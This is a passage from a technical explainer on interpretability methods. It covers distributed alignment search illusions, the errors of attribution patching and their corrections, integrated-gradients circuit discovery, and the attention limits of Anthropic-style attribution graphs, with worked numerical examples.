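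The IOI case is different. The average logit difference was about 3.3, so a 46.7% fall lowers the odds from roughly 27:1 to 6:1. Several heads share the position signal, and Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects this large would together reverse the model's choice.

The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that this aligns the network with a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and that the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues also suggest that the illusion is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The IOI experiment avoids this problem by testing on new names and a new template.

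The two papers agree on where GPT-2 small stores the position signal. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and measured an interchange intervention accuracy of 70% for directions in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% for directions in the MLP's neurons. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of this information.

Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues still disagree about what counts as part of the network's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two directions that both carry the signal and cancel each other, in which case patching one of them would reveal something real. The small network supports this view, because rotating its axes makes the misleading direction the one that carries the input to the output, while the other two become disconnected and dormant. Wu and colleagues regard such alternative descriptions as normal, since linear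 algebra has no preferred axes.

Makelov and colleagues reply that the boundaries between heads and MLPs matter because these components do different kinds of work. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating heads contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Their argument is the better one for claims about which component handles name order in ordinary sentences, and the result with random weights is hard to explain otherwise. The effect is real on either view, so it still supports claims about what a patch can make the model do.

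### When a part has more effect than the whole

If the search causes the problem, a different search might avoid it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) makes this argument for its own method, which looks for groups of directions that vary almost independently rather than for patches with a large effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) directly tested how much of a learned effect comes from the training objective.

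They started from an oddity that also appears in the IOI table: the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole stream (123.6%). Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To first order, the straight-line assumption behind attribution patching, the effects are

whole activation: w · Δ

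direction d: (w · d)(d · Δ)

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the separate effects add up to w · Δ. One direction's effect can therefore be larger than this total only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, the inputs differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output reads both coordinates equally, so w = (1, 1). Patching everything changes the output by 1. Patching the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the full patch because it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same in both inputs. If the output reads only the second coordinate, so that w = (0, 1), patching everything has no effect, but patching the new halfway direction still changes the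 output by 0.5. This is the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe, where the first coordinate is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant.

### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz needed a reference that training could not inflate, so they chose whole-state patching, which copies the entire residual stream at the chosen place from the source run. This involves no training, so it can transfer only what the network computed there. At the last position after the final layer, copying the state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, because only the last normalisation and the unembedding follow. They call the resulting change T.

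The running example is a movie review that Qwen2.5-0.5B completes with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Replacing the positive words in the review with negative ones changes the log odds of "terrible" over "great" by T. Copying all 896 numbers of the final state also changes the log odds by exactly T. Patching one direction learned by DAS changes them by 2.98 T.

Here DAS used cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable. It has no reason to stop at T. The geometry leaves plenty of room to go further: on tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the state and the direction that the output reads was 79.7°. If all pairs share one reading direction and the angle between the two is θ, the largest effect of a single direction is, to first order,

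T × ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

which is about 3.3 T at that angle.

The researchers then changed only the objective. They tested fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, in 1,168 combinations of model and task. With cross-entropy, the learned effect exceeded T in 1,103 combinations, and the median for each model was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T. They trained again from the same random directions with a squared error that penalised any departure from T, and the median result was 3.0% away from T. This is expected of a loss that targets T, but the comparison shows that the size of a learned effect depends largely on the training objective.

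In earlier layers, a single position usually carries only part of the effect, so the reference is the effect of patching the whole state at that position. Across six small models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than this reference at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At the verb in the movie review, in layer 10, patching the whole state had an effect of about 0.1 T, while patching the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 T. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region of the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

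In these layers, using T as the target for the squared error no longer removed the excess, because T is larger than what most single positions contribute. Using the whole-state effect for each place as the target instead brought the results close to that effect.

This changes the meaning of some published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, DAS has a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the gap to excess effect, so the higher score isn't evidence that DAS found the concept more precisely.

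### What whole-state patching cannot settle

Comparing a direction's effect with that of patching the whole state checks the size of the effect but can't show whether the direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, patching the misleading direction changes the output from 1 to 5, exactly as much as patching all three units, so the comparison does not expose the problem. In the IOI study, patching the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, yet the direction passed the other tests that Makelov and colleagues ran. A larger effect than whole-state patching is a reason to distrust the size of the effect, but the direction may still be a good one.

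The reference can itself produce unusual states. Copying the whole state at only the adjective and the verb of a movie review, and leaving the other positions at their base values, mixes two runs. In two middle layers of Pythia-410m, this mixture gave about 120% of T, meaning it moved the output further than the complete source input did.

The comparison also does not show whether Makelov or Wu is right. Whole-state patching measures only a net effect, so an MLP would score zero if it played no part in the task or if it carried two opposing signals that cancelled.

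## How large the error of a linear estimate is

A learned direction can exaggerate an effect because the search selects for any direction that changes the output. Attribution patching involves no search, but it assumes that the output changes linearly as an activation moves from a to a′. When the change is not linear, calculus gives an expression for the error.

### The terms the estimate leaves out

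Write δ for the change in the activation, a′ − a. For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes as the activation changes. The curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, measures how much the output curves along the direction of the patch. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term, so its error is the curvature term plus the remainder. Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the curvature term, so estimates are usually more accurate for small patches than for large ones.

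Suppose M(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 9, a true change of 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so the linear estimate of the change is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the curvature term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding it to the linear estimate gives exactly 8, because a quadratic has no higher-order terms.

A saturated function is harder to approximate. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and is nearly flat at both ends. If a moves from 6 to −6, the output falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, an actual change of −0.995. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −0.03. Adding the curvature term, −0.18, brings the estimate to −0.21. This still misses almost four fifths of the change, because the slope and curvature are both measured at 6, where the function is nearly flat.

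Attention behaves like this because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, when only one key changes, the softmax weight on its position is a sigmoid of the attention score. The example could describe a head that puts 99.8% of its attention on one word before the patch and 0.2% after.

### Inaccurate estimates that still found circuits

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) was the first paper to use attribution patching systematically to find circuits, and it also gave direct evidence of the technique's errors. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every connection between components from a single backward pass and keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

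On the task of completing Python function documentation, they compared the scores with the results of patching each connection. The R² was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which they interpret to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. To find out why, they gradually moved some of the worst-estimated connections from their original values to their altered ones. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change.

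EAP nevertheless recovered published circuits better than ACDC, which uses real patching, on two of three tasks. One reason is that a ranking can be correct even when the estimates are the wrong size. If every estimate were twice the true effect, the order would still be right. ACDC also has weaknesses unrelated to measurement accuracy, such as deleting one of two redundant connections. Syed and colleagues got the best results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections.

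However, overlap with a published circuit is a weak test, because a few false negatives can make a circuit perform badly even if most of the ranking is right. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%. On subject-verb agreement, an EAP circuit of about 250 connections overlapped heavily with the one found by activation patching but performed much worse, probably because it lacked the crucial connection from the embeddings to the first MLP.

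### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues studied false negatives in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Many of the worst were queries and keys for which the gradient in the original run was close to zero, even though replacing them greatly changed the attention weights.

Their remedy is to calculate the saturated step exactly and use the gradient only after it. For a query, the procedure is:

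1. Take the query from the altered run and the keys from the original run.
2. Recompute the softmax to get the attention weights that the patch would produce.
3. Subtract the original weights, and multiply the difference by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

In the sigmoid example, the change in the weight is now −0.995 instead of −0.03. The procedure for keys is similar, and correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among the attention components of the largest model.

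### Effects that cancel

The other cause of false negatives is that a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later components can nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient gives the correct direct effect but overstates the indirect one by 10%, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, which is 90% too low.

GradDrop, the remedy that Kramár and colleagues propose, disrupts the cancellation between direct and indirect effects. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a model with 24 layers, suppose that one later layer carries the whole indirect effect of −9.9. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives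 0.1. The formula divides the sum by 23 rather than 24 to account for the zero from the component's own layer, so the score is 12.2/23 = 0.53. This is still about half the true effect, but it is over five times the original estimate, so the component is much more likely to appear near the top of the ranking.

The evidence that cancellation causes these errors is reasonable but limited. Among the neurons whose rank GradDrop corrected most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. A third neuron had no direct effect, so its error must have another explanation, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

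Kramár and colleagues call the combination of the two fixes AtP\*. They recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to vary between prompts and matters less in an average. They recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons when the effects are averaged over many prompts.

AtP\* can still miss components, so the AtP\* paper also describes a check on components with low scores. The researcher patches random subsets of these components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking missed, at a chosen confidence level. The check assumes that effects roughly add up when several components change together, which is not true of the AND and OR circuits described earlier.

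All these results concern rankings. Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes a researcher would need to find the most important components, and they say they have no evidence on how closely the estimates match the true effect sizes.

### How closely relevance patching matches

Relevance patching replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients, and its estimates are much closer to the true effects on the IOI task. Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences in which they swapped the subject and the indirect object, and calculated the correlation between each method's estimates and the results of activation patching. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for relevance patching.

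| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates were unrelated to the true effects, while relevance patching reproduced the pattern of those effects almost perfectly. Jafari and colleagues applied no special rule to attention in these experiments, the half rule doesn't apply to GPT-2, and their rule for linear layers gives the same result as the gradient. The whole improvement in GPT-2 therefore seems to come from treating the LayerNorm divisor and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input as constants.

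The advantage is smaller for attention outputs, where gradients often work well already, and relevance patching was slightly worse in GPT-2 small. It also did not solve the problem in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested. Correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1. The table therefore supports using relevance patching to decide which components to examine, but not to measure how much each one matters.

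Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, and the method needed only one backward pass.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Correcting a linear estimate for the curvature of a component's own activation function can make it less accurate. For an MLP neuron with input z and activation function f, a natural correction is ½ f″(z)δ², where f″ is the second derivative of f and δ is the change in z. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested this correction and found that it produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

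The neuron's own curvature barely predicted the curvature of the final output. Their correlation was 0.04, and they differed by a factor of 2 to 66 across three families of models. A neuron's output passes through later attention heads, MLPs and normalisations before it affects the prediction, and these can bend the response far more or less than the neuron's own function does. Recomputing one softmax exactly, as AtP\* does, does not correct for any of that later curvature.

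Zhang and Wang therefore calculate the curvature term for everything downstream of the component. They also turn it into a reliability score:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |linear estimate|

A high score means an unreliable estimate. For the quadratic example the score is 4/4 = 1, which correctly indicates that the error is as large as the estimate. For the sigmoid the score is about 6, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable but understates the error, which is about 33 times the estimate.

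The score can also miss a large error completely. In the three-node network with a backup, the output is a straight line for values of A near 4, so the curvature and the score are both 0, although the linear estimate is four times the true effect. Transformers mostly use smooth functions, which have no sharp corners, but the curvature of these functions can also be close to zero far from a bend.

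In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that inaccurate. A researcher who wants to avoid false negatives may find that acceptable, since the flagged components only receive a further check.

### Correcting the curvature in one step or several

The full Hessian would be enormous, but the correction needs only its product with δ. The researcher computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the resulting number to get Hδ. Another dot product with δ gives δᵀHδ. On Pythia-410M, this Hessian-vector correction took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

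When the patch is large, the curvature at the starting point can be as misleading as the slope. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into K equal steps and measure both again at the start of each step. Their upper limit on the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K². For the sigmoid, four steps starting at 6, 3, 0 and −3 give a total of −1.04, which is much closer to the true value of −0.995 than the −0.21 from one step.

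The table gives some of their results for attention heads. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, greater-than | 7.4% | 0.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
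| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

On Pythia-410M's IOI prompts, one correction more than doubled the error. The correction overshot because the patches were so large that the curvature at the start of the path no longer described the rest of it. With five steps, the estimate was only about four percentage points better than the uncorrected one.

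The errors are most worrying on factual recall, where even after five steps the average error for the most important heads was between 32% and 64% of the range in all the models tested. A median over all components would hide this. For attention heads in Pythia-410M on the same task, the median error of attribution patching was 4.1%, compared with 68.7% for the top five heads. The two figures use different denominators, but the contrast suggests that a method can be accurate for most heads and still be badly wrong about the few a researcher cares about.

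In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 is part of the published IOI circuit and has the seventh-largest true effect, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. With the correction, all of the top 20 heads matched the top 20 from activation patching, up from 19 without it. The correction hardly changed the overall ranking of the 144 heads, so the benefit came from heads near the top-20 cutoff.

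### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between a and a′ and multiplies the average by δ, so it needs no second derivatives. For the sigmoid, the slopes at 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5 average 0.080, which gives an estimate of −0.96. The estimate approaches the exact change as more points are used, because integrating the slope along the path gives the total change.

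This guarantee applies to one component at a time. Suppose the output is a × b, and the altered prompt moves both a and b from 1 to 3. Patching a alone changes the output from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. Integrated gradients for a alone also gives 2, since the slope stays at 1 while b is fixed. If both values move together, the slope for a rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2, so a gets a score of 4. By symmetry b also gets 4, and the scores add up to 8, the true effect of changing both. The scores divide the joint effect fairly, but they don't estimate the effect of patching either component alone.

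Circuit researchers nearly always change all the activations together, because a separate path for each component takes too much compute. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the standard version, EAP-IG, which blends the embeddings of the two prompts in varying proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. The compute this takes doesn't depend on the number of components. Separate paths for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, with ten points each, take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching each head exactly would take only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so approximating with separate paths saves no compute.

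The same argument applies to the Hessian-vector correction. Calculating it for one head takes two backward passes, while patching the head takes one forward pass, so the correction saves compute only when one calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang attribute its speed on large models to this batching. But changing every component at once includes the interactions between them. For a × b, a batched correction would also score a at 4 instead of 2.

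In Zhang and Wang's experiments, separate integrated gradients and the five-step correction had similar errors on most tasks. On Pythia-410M's factual prompts, the errors were 63.9% and 64.4%, respectively. Both methods should approach the patching result as the number of steps grows, but on the same model's IOI prompts, the error of integrated gradients was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. If coarse steps caused the error, using more points should have reduced it. Some of the remaining error is therefore probably not a Taylor error, and may come from a mismatch between the change these methods follow and the patch used as the reference.

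### Choosing a different path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that a straight path wastes gradient evaluations in saturated regions. For a connection in the IOI task, they found a gradient close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. In principle, these flat stretches do no harm, since the output isn't changing there and they should contribute nothing to the estimate. But with only five points on the path, few are left for the part where the output changes.

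EAP-GP chooses its path step by step, each time moving the activation in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared difference between the model's current output and its output on the altered prompt. It then averages the gradients at the points along the path and multiplies the average by the straight-line difference between the two activations.

The tested circuits kept 2.5% of the connections in GPT-2 small. A score of 0% matches the full model's performance on altered prompts, and 100% matches its performance on the original prompts.

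| Method | IOI faithfulness | Greater-than faithfulness | Time for IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 seconds |

The IOI result is a clear practical improvement, though EAP-GP needs nearly five times as much computation as EAP-IG and has a weaker theoretical basis. It multiplies the gradients on a curved path by a straight-line difference, which doesn't give the total change along that path, so it loses the guarantee that makes integrated gradients exact. More steps also made some circuits less faithful, which shouldn't happen with a true integral. EAP-GP's scores are best regarded as a successful way to choose connections rather than as measurements of their effects.

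Averaging over a path also makes it possible to use KL divergence, the measure that Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC. Syed and colleagues had found that attribution patching can't use it, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero in the original run, so its gradient is zero for every activation. Other points on the path have usable gradients. But *Beyond Patching* notes that KL divergence treats all shifts in probability alike, whether they help or hurt the right answer, so EAP-IG with this measure can omit components that make important negative contributions.

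### Blended activations are off-distribution too

Gradient methods are meant to avoid the unnatural states that patching creates, and ordinary attribution patching does, because it takes its gradients from the original run and its replacement value from another real run. Integrated gradients and multi-step corrections may not, because they take gradients at blends of two activations, which can lie outside the natural region. For example, an embedding halfway between "Mary" and "John" belongs to no word in the vocabulary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that averaging can have the same effect, since the mean of points on a circle lies at its centre, where none of the points are.

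How much the intermediate states matter depends on the estimate. If only one component moves, the slopes along the path add up to the effect of the patch however strange those states are, so the estimate is no less natural than the patch. If all the components move together, the path determines how the total effect is divided among them, as in the a × b example. The model's behaviour on meaningless intermediate states can then change which components look important, so using EAP-IG does not avoid the problem of off-distribution interventions.

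### Correcting the rest with a few exact patches

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues use a few exact patches to correct the estimates for components they never patch. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on many components' estimates being wrong in the same direction on a given prompt.

For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

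1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching, and sort the components into eight groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Patch a small random sample from each group, and record how far each estimate was from the true effect.
3. Add the median of these errors to every estimate that remains unchecked.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

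The correction should use the median error rather than the mean because a few errors are huge. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, the median is 0.02 but the mean is about 0.20, and correcting by the mean would make most estimates worse. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the correction from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and almost doubled on IOI.

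Experiments on MLP neurons compared the method, using 256 exact patches per layer, with patching only the largest estimates in the same running time. In Gemma 2 9B, the average error fell by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual recall. In Qwen3-32B, it fell by 14% to 18%, although the patches covered only 1% of the neurons. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma, so the correction is more useful for estimating the whole distribution of effects than for finding the top few components.

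A second version uses exact patches on earlier prompts to correct estimates on new ones. If a head's estimate is too low by about the same amount on most prompts, a few exact patches show the average error, and the researcher can correct the head's average effect on new prompts without patching it again. On factual recall, where curvature corrections had helped little, this reduced the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two kinds of correction can't be compared directly from these results, because the models and measures differ and an average over prompts is easier to correct than a single prompt. Still, an exact patch captures the whole error, including any part that a curvature correction misses because the Hessian doesn't describe it.

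On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen which heads to patch on each prompt by the size of their estimates, so they measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimate was unusually large. They think a head's errors on those prompts were probably not typical of its errors on other prompts.

They also tried learning the correction from curvature instead of exact patches. To reduce the effect of interactions on batched calculations, they gave each component's change a random sign and averaged over several draws. In the a × b example, the interaction adds 2 to a's estimate when the signs agree and subtracts 2 when they differ, so it averages to zero. The correction learned from curvature cut the error on factual recall by 46%, less than the one learned from exact patches, but it also reduced the error on the IOI averages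 that the exact-patch correction had made worse.

Guided-AP corrects estimates of the effect of changing one component alone. Zhang and colleagues caution that even very accurate estimates of these effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because testing a circuit means changing many components at once.

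## What is lost when attention and normalisation are held constant

Information flow routes and the relevance rules for transformers both treat attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. This makes a head's output a weighted sum, which a researcher can split exactly into its terms.

Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the values there are 1 and 0. Its output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. With the weights fixed, the decomposition attributes all of this output to whatever wrote the first value. If a key then changes so that the weights swap, the output falls to 0.1 even though the values are the same. The change in the key causes the entire drop of 0.8, but the decomposition attributes none of the original output to the key.

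An ordinary gradient would have attributed some of the effect to the key. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first attention score is 2.2 above the second, so swapping the weights takes a score change of 4.4. The slope of the output with respect to the score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the estimated drop is 0.4, half the true drop. Freezing the weights makes the estimate zero.

Fixing the divisor also hides how one component can shrink another's contribution. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), where component A wrote the 3 and component B wrote the 4. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, 3.54, so the first entry becomes 0.85. Without B, the stream is (3, 0), the divisor is 2.12, and the first entry becomes 1.41. B therefore shrinks A's contribution by 40%, but if the divisor is fixed at 3.54, the first entry stays at 0.85 when B is removed.

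### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, presents a method that holds attention and normalisation constant. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which traces the steps from the input words to a chosen output word.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. It takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, and a penalty during training keeps most of its units at zero on any given token. Many of these units, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or an intention to name a sport. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer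 and all later ones.

The transcoders trained to imitate the MLPs had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. These excluded prompts that were easy for the original model or that it got wrong.

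To get an exact match on a particular prompt, they build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
3. Add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, as a constant. These constants are the graph's error nodes.
4. Fix the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values.

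The input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

where the weight adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads, without passing through another feature. Suppose two features have activations of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 to a third, and an error node adds 0.1. The third feature's input is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there.

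Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the sums over paths of every length are

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

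where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, two strong routes that cancel each other can both survive.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku showed one route that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, but by the same reasoning it should have been 92. The researchers advise caution about such interpretations.

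### Do the graphs predict perturbations?

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output on its own prompt by construction, but it may compute that output through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore perturbed features in the original model and compared the effects with the attribution graph's predictions.

When each feature was ablated in turn on 20 prompts, its influence in the graph predicted the change in the model's output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of these ablations on later features was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly.

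A broader test applied the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors cause this divergence in size. In the original model, a large perturbation increases the divisor, which partly shrinks the perturbation. In the replacement model the divisor stays fixed, so this shrinking doesn't happen.

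These experiments can't show what freezing attention leaves out, because Ameisen and colleagues also fixed the attention weights in the original model while perturbing it. This makes some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment automatic. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites B, and B excites C. With attention fixed, the edge from A to B and the experiment measure nearly the same linear effect, so they concede that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The experiment is informative because it also tests whether C and the output then change as predicted.

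### When attention is the interesting part

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. The model attended to that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this.

The same thing happens on a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

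The defence of attribution graphs is that they were openly designed to answer a narrower question. Elhage and colleagues had already separated the question of what a head moves, given where it attends, from the question of why it attends there. Attribution graphs address only the first question. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, crediting the value is correct if the question is where the 0.9 came from under those weights. It is a mistake only if someone uses the result to predict the effect of changing a key. This defence is fair, but readers can't tell from the graph when the omitted question is the important one. The edge from "Sally" is real, so the explanation can look complete even when it leaves out what matters.

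Ameisen and colleagues list other limits that have nothing to do with attention:

- **Error nodes can hide the mechanism.** When they gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.
- **Inactive features are missing.** Haiku has "can't answer" features that features for familiar names suppress. To find them, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A method that needs no contrasting prompt had to borrow one.
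- **Features can be too narrow.** They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. They often group similar features by hand into what they call supernodes.
- **The transcoder can take shortcuts.** On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer has a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in layer 1, which is easier to read but may not be how the model works.

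### Crediting pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention scores. Before the softmax, a score is a product of the residual stream at the query position and the stream at the key position. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (activation of query feature i) × (activation of key feature j) × (weight for the pair i, j)

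Suppose the query position has features with activations of 2 and 1, and the key position has features with activations of 3 and 1. Each pair of query and key features adds the product of its two activations and its weight to the attention score. If the first pair has a weight of 0.5, the second pair −1 and the cross pairs 0, the score is (2 × 3 × 0.5) − (1 × 1 × 1) = 2. The key now gets credit for the score, but jointly with the query. The full version also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

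A researcher also needs to know which heads contribute to each edge. The number of possible paths through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and linking only adjacent layers, so no edge passes through a chain of heads. Several heads in the same layer can still share an edge, and they calculate each head's contribution. However, contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear with this method, and may describe only the particular prompt.

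On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they recovered both missing steps. First, "Sally" attends to "Aunt" because features for a first name match features for a title that precedes a name, and this marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. The second "Aunt" then attends to "Sally", partly because features for names of aunts and uncles match at the two positions. Suppressing those features on the key side of the relevant heads made the model stop copying "Sally" and suggest generic aunts' names instead.

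Getting this result required altering roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. With attention fixed in the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. The suspected reason is that other heads normally start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop. Freezing attention during a check can therefore make an intervention look more effective than it would be in the intact model.

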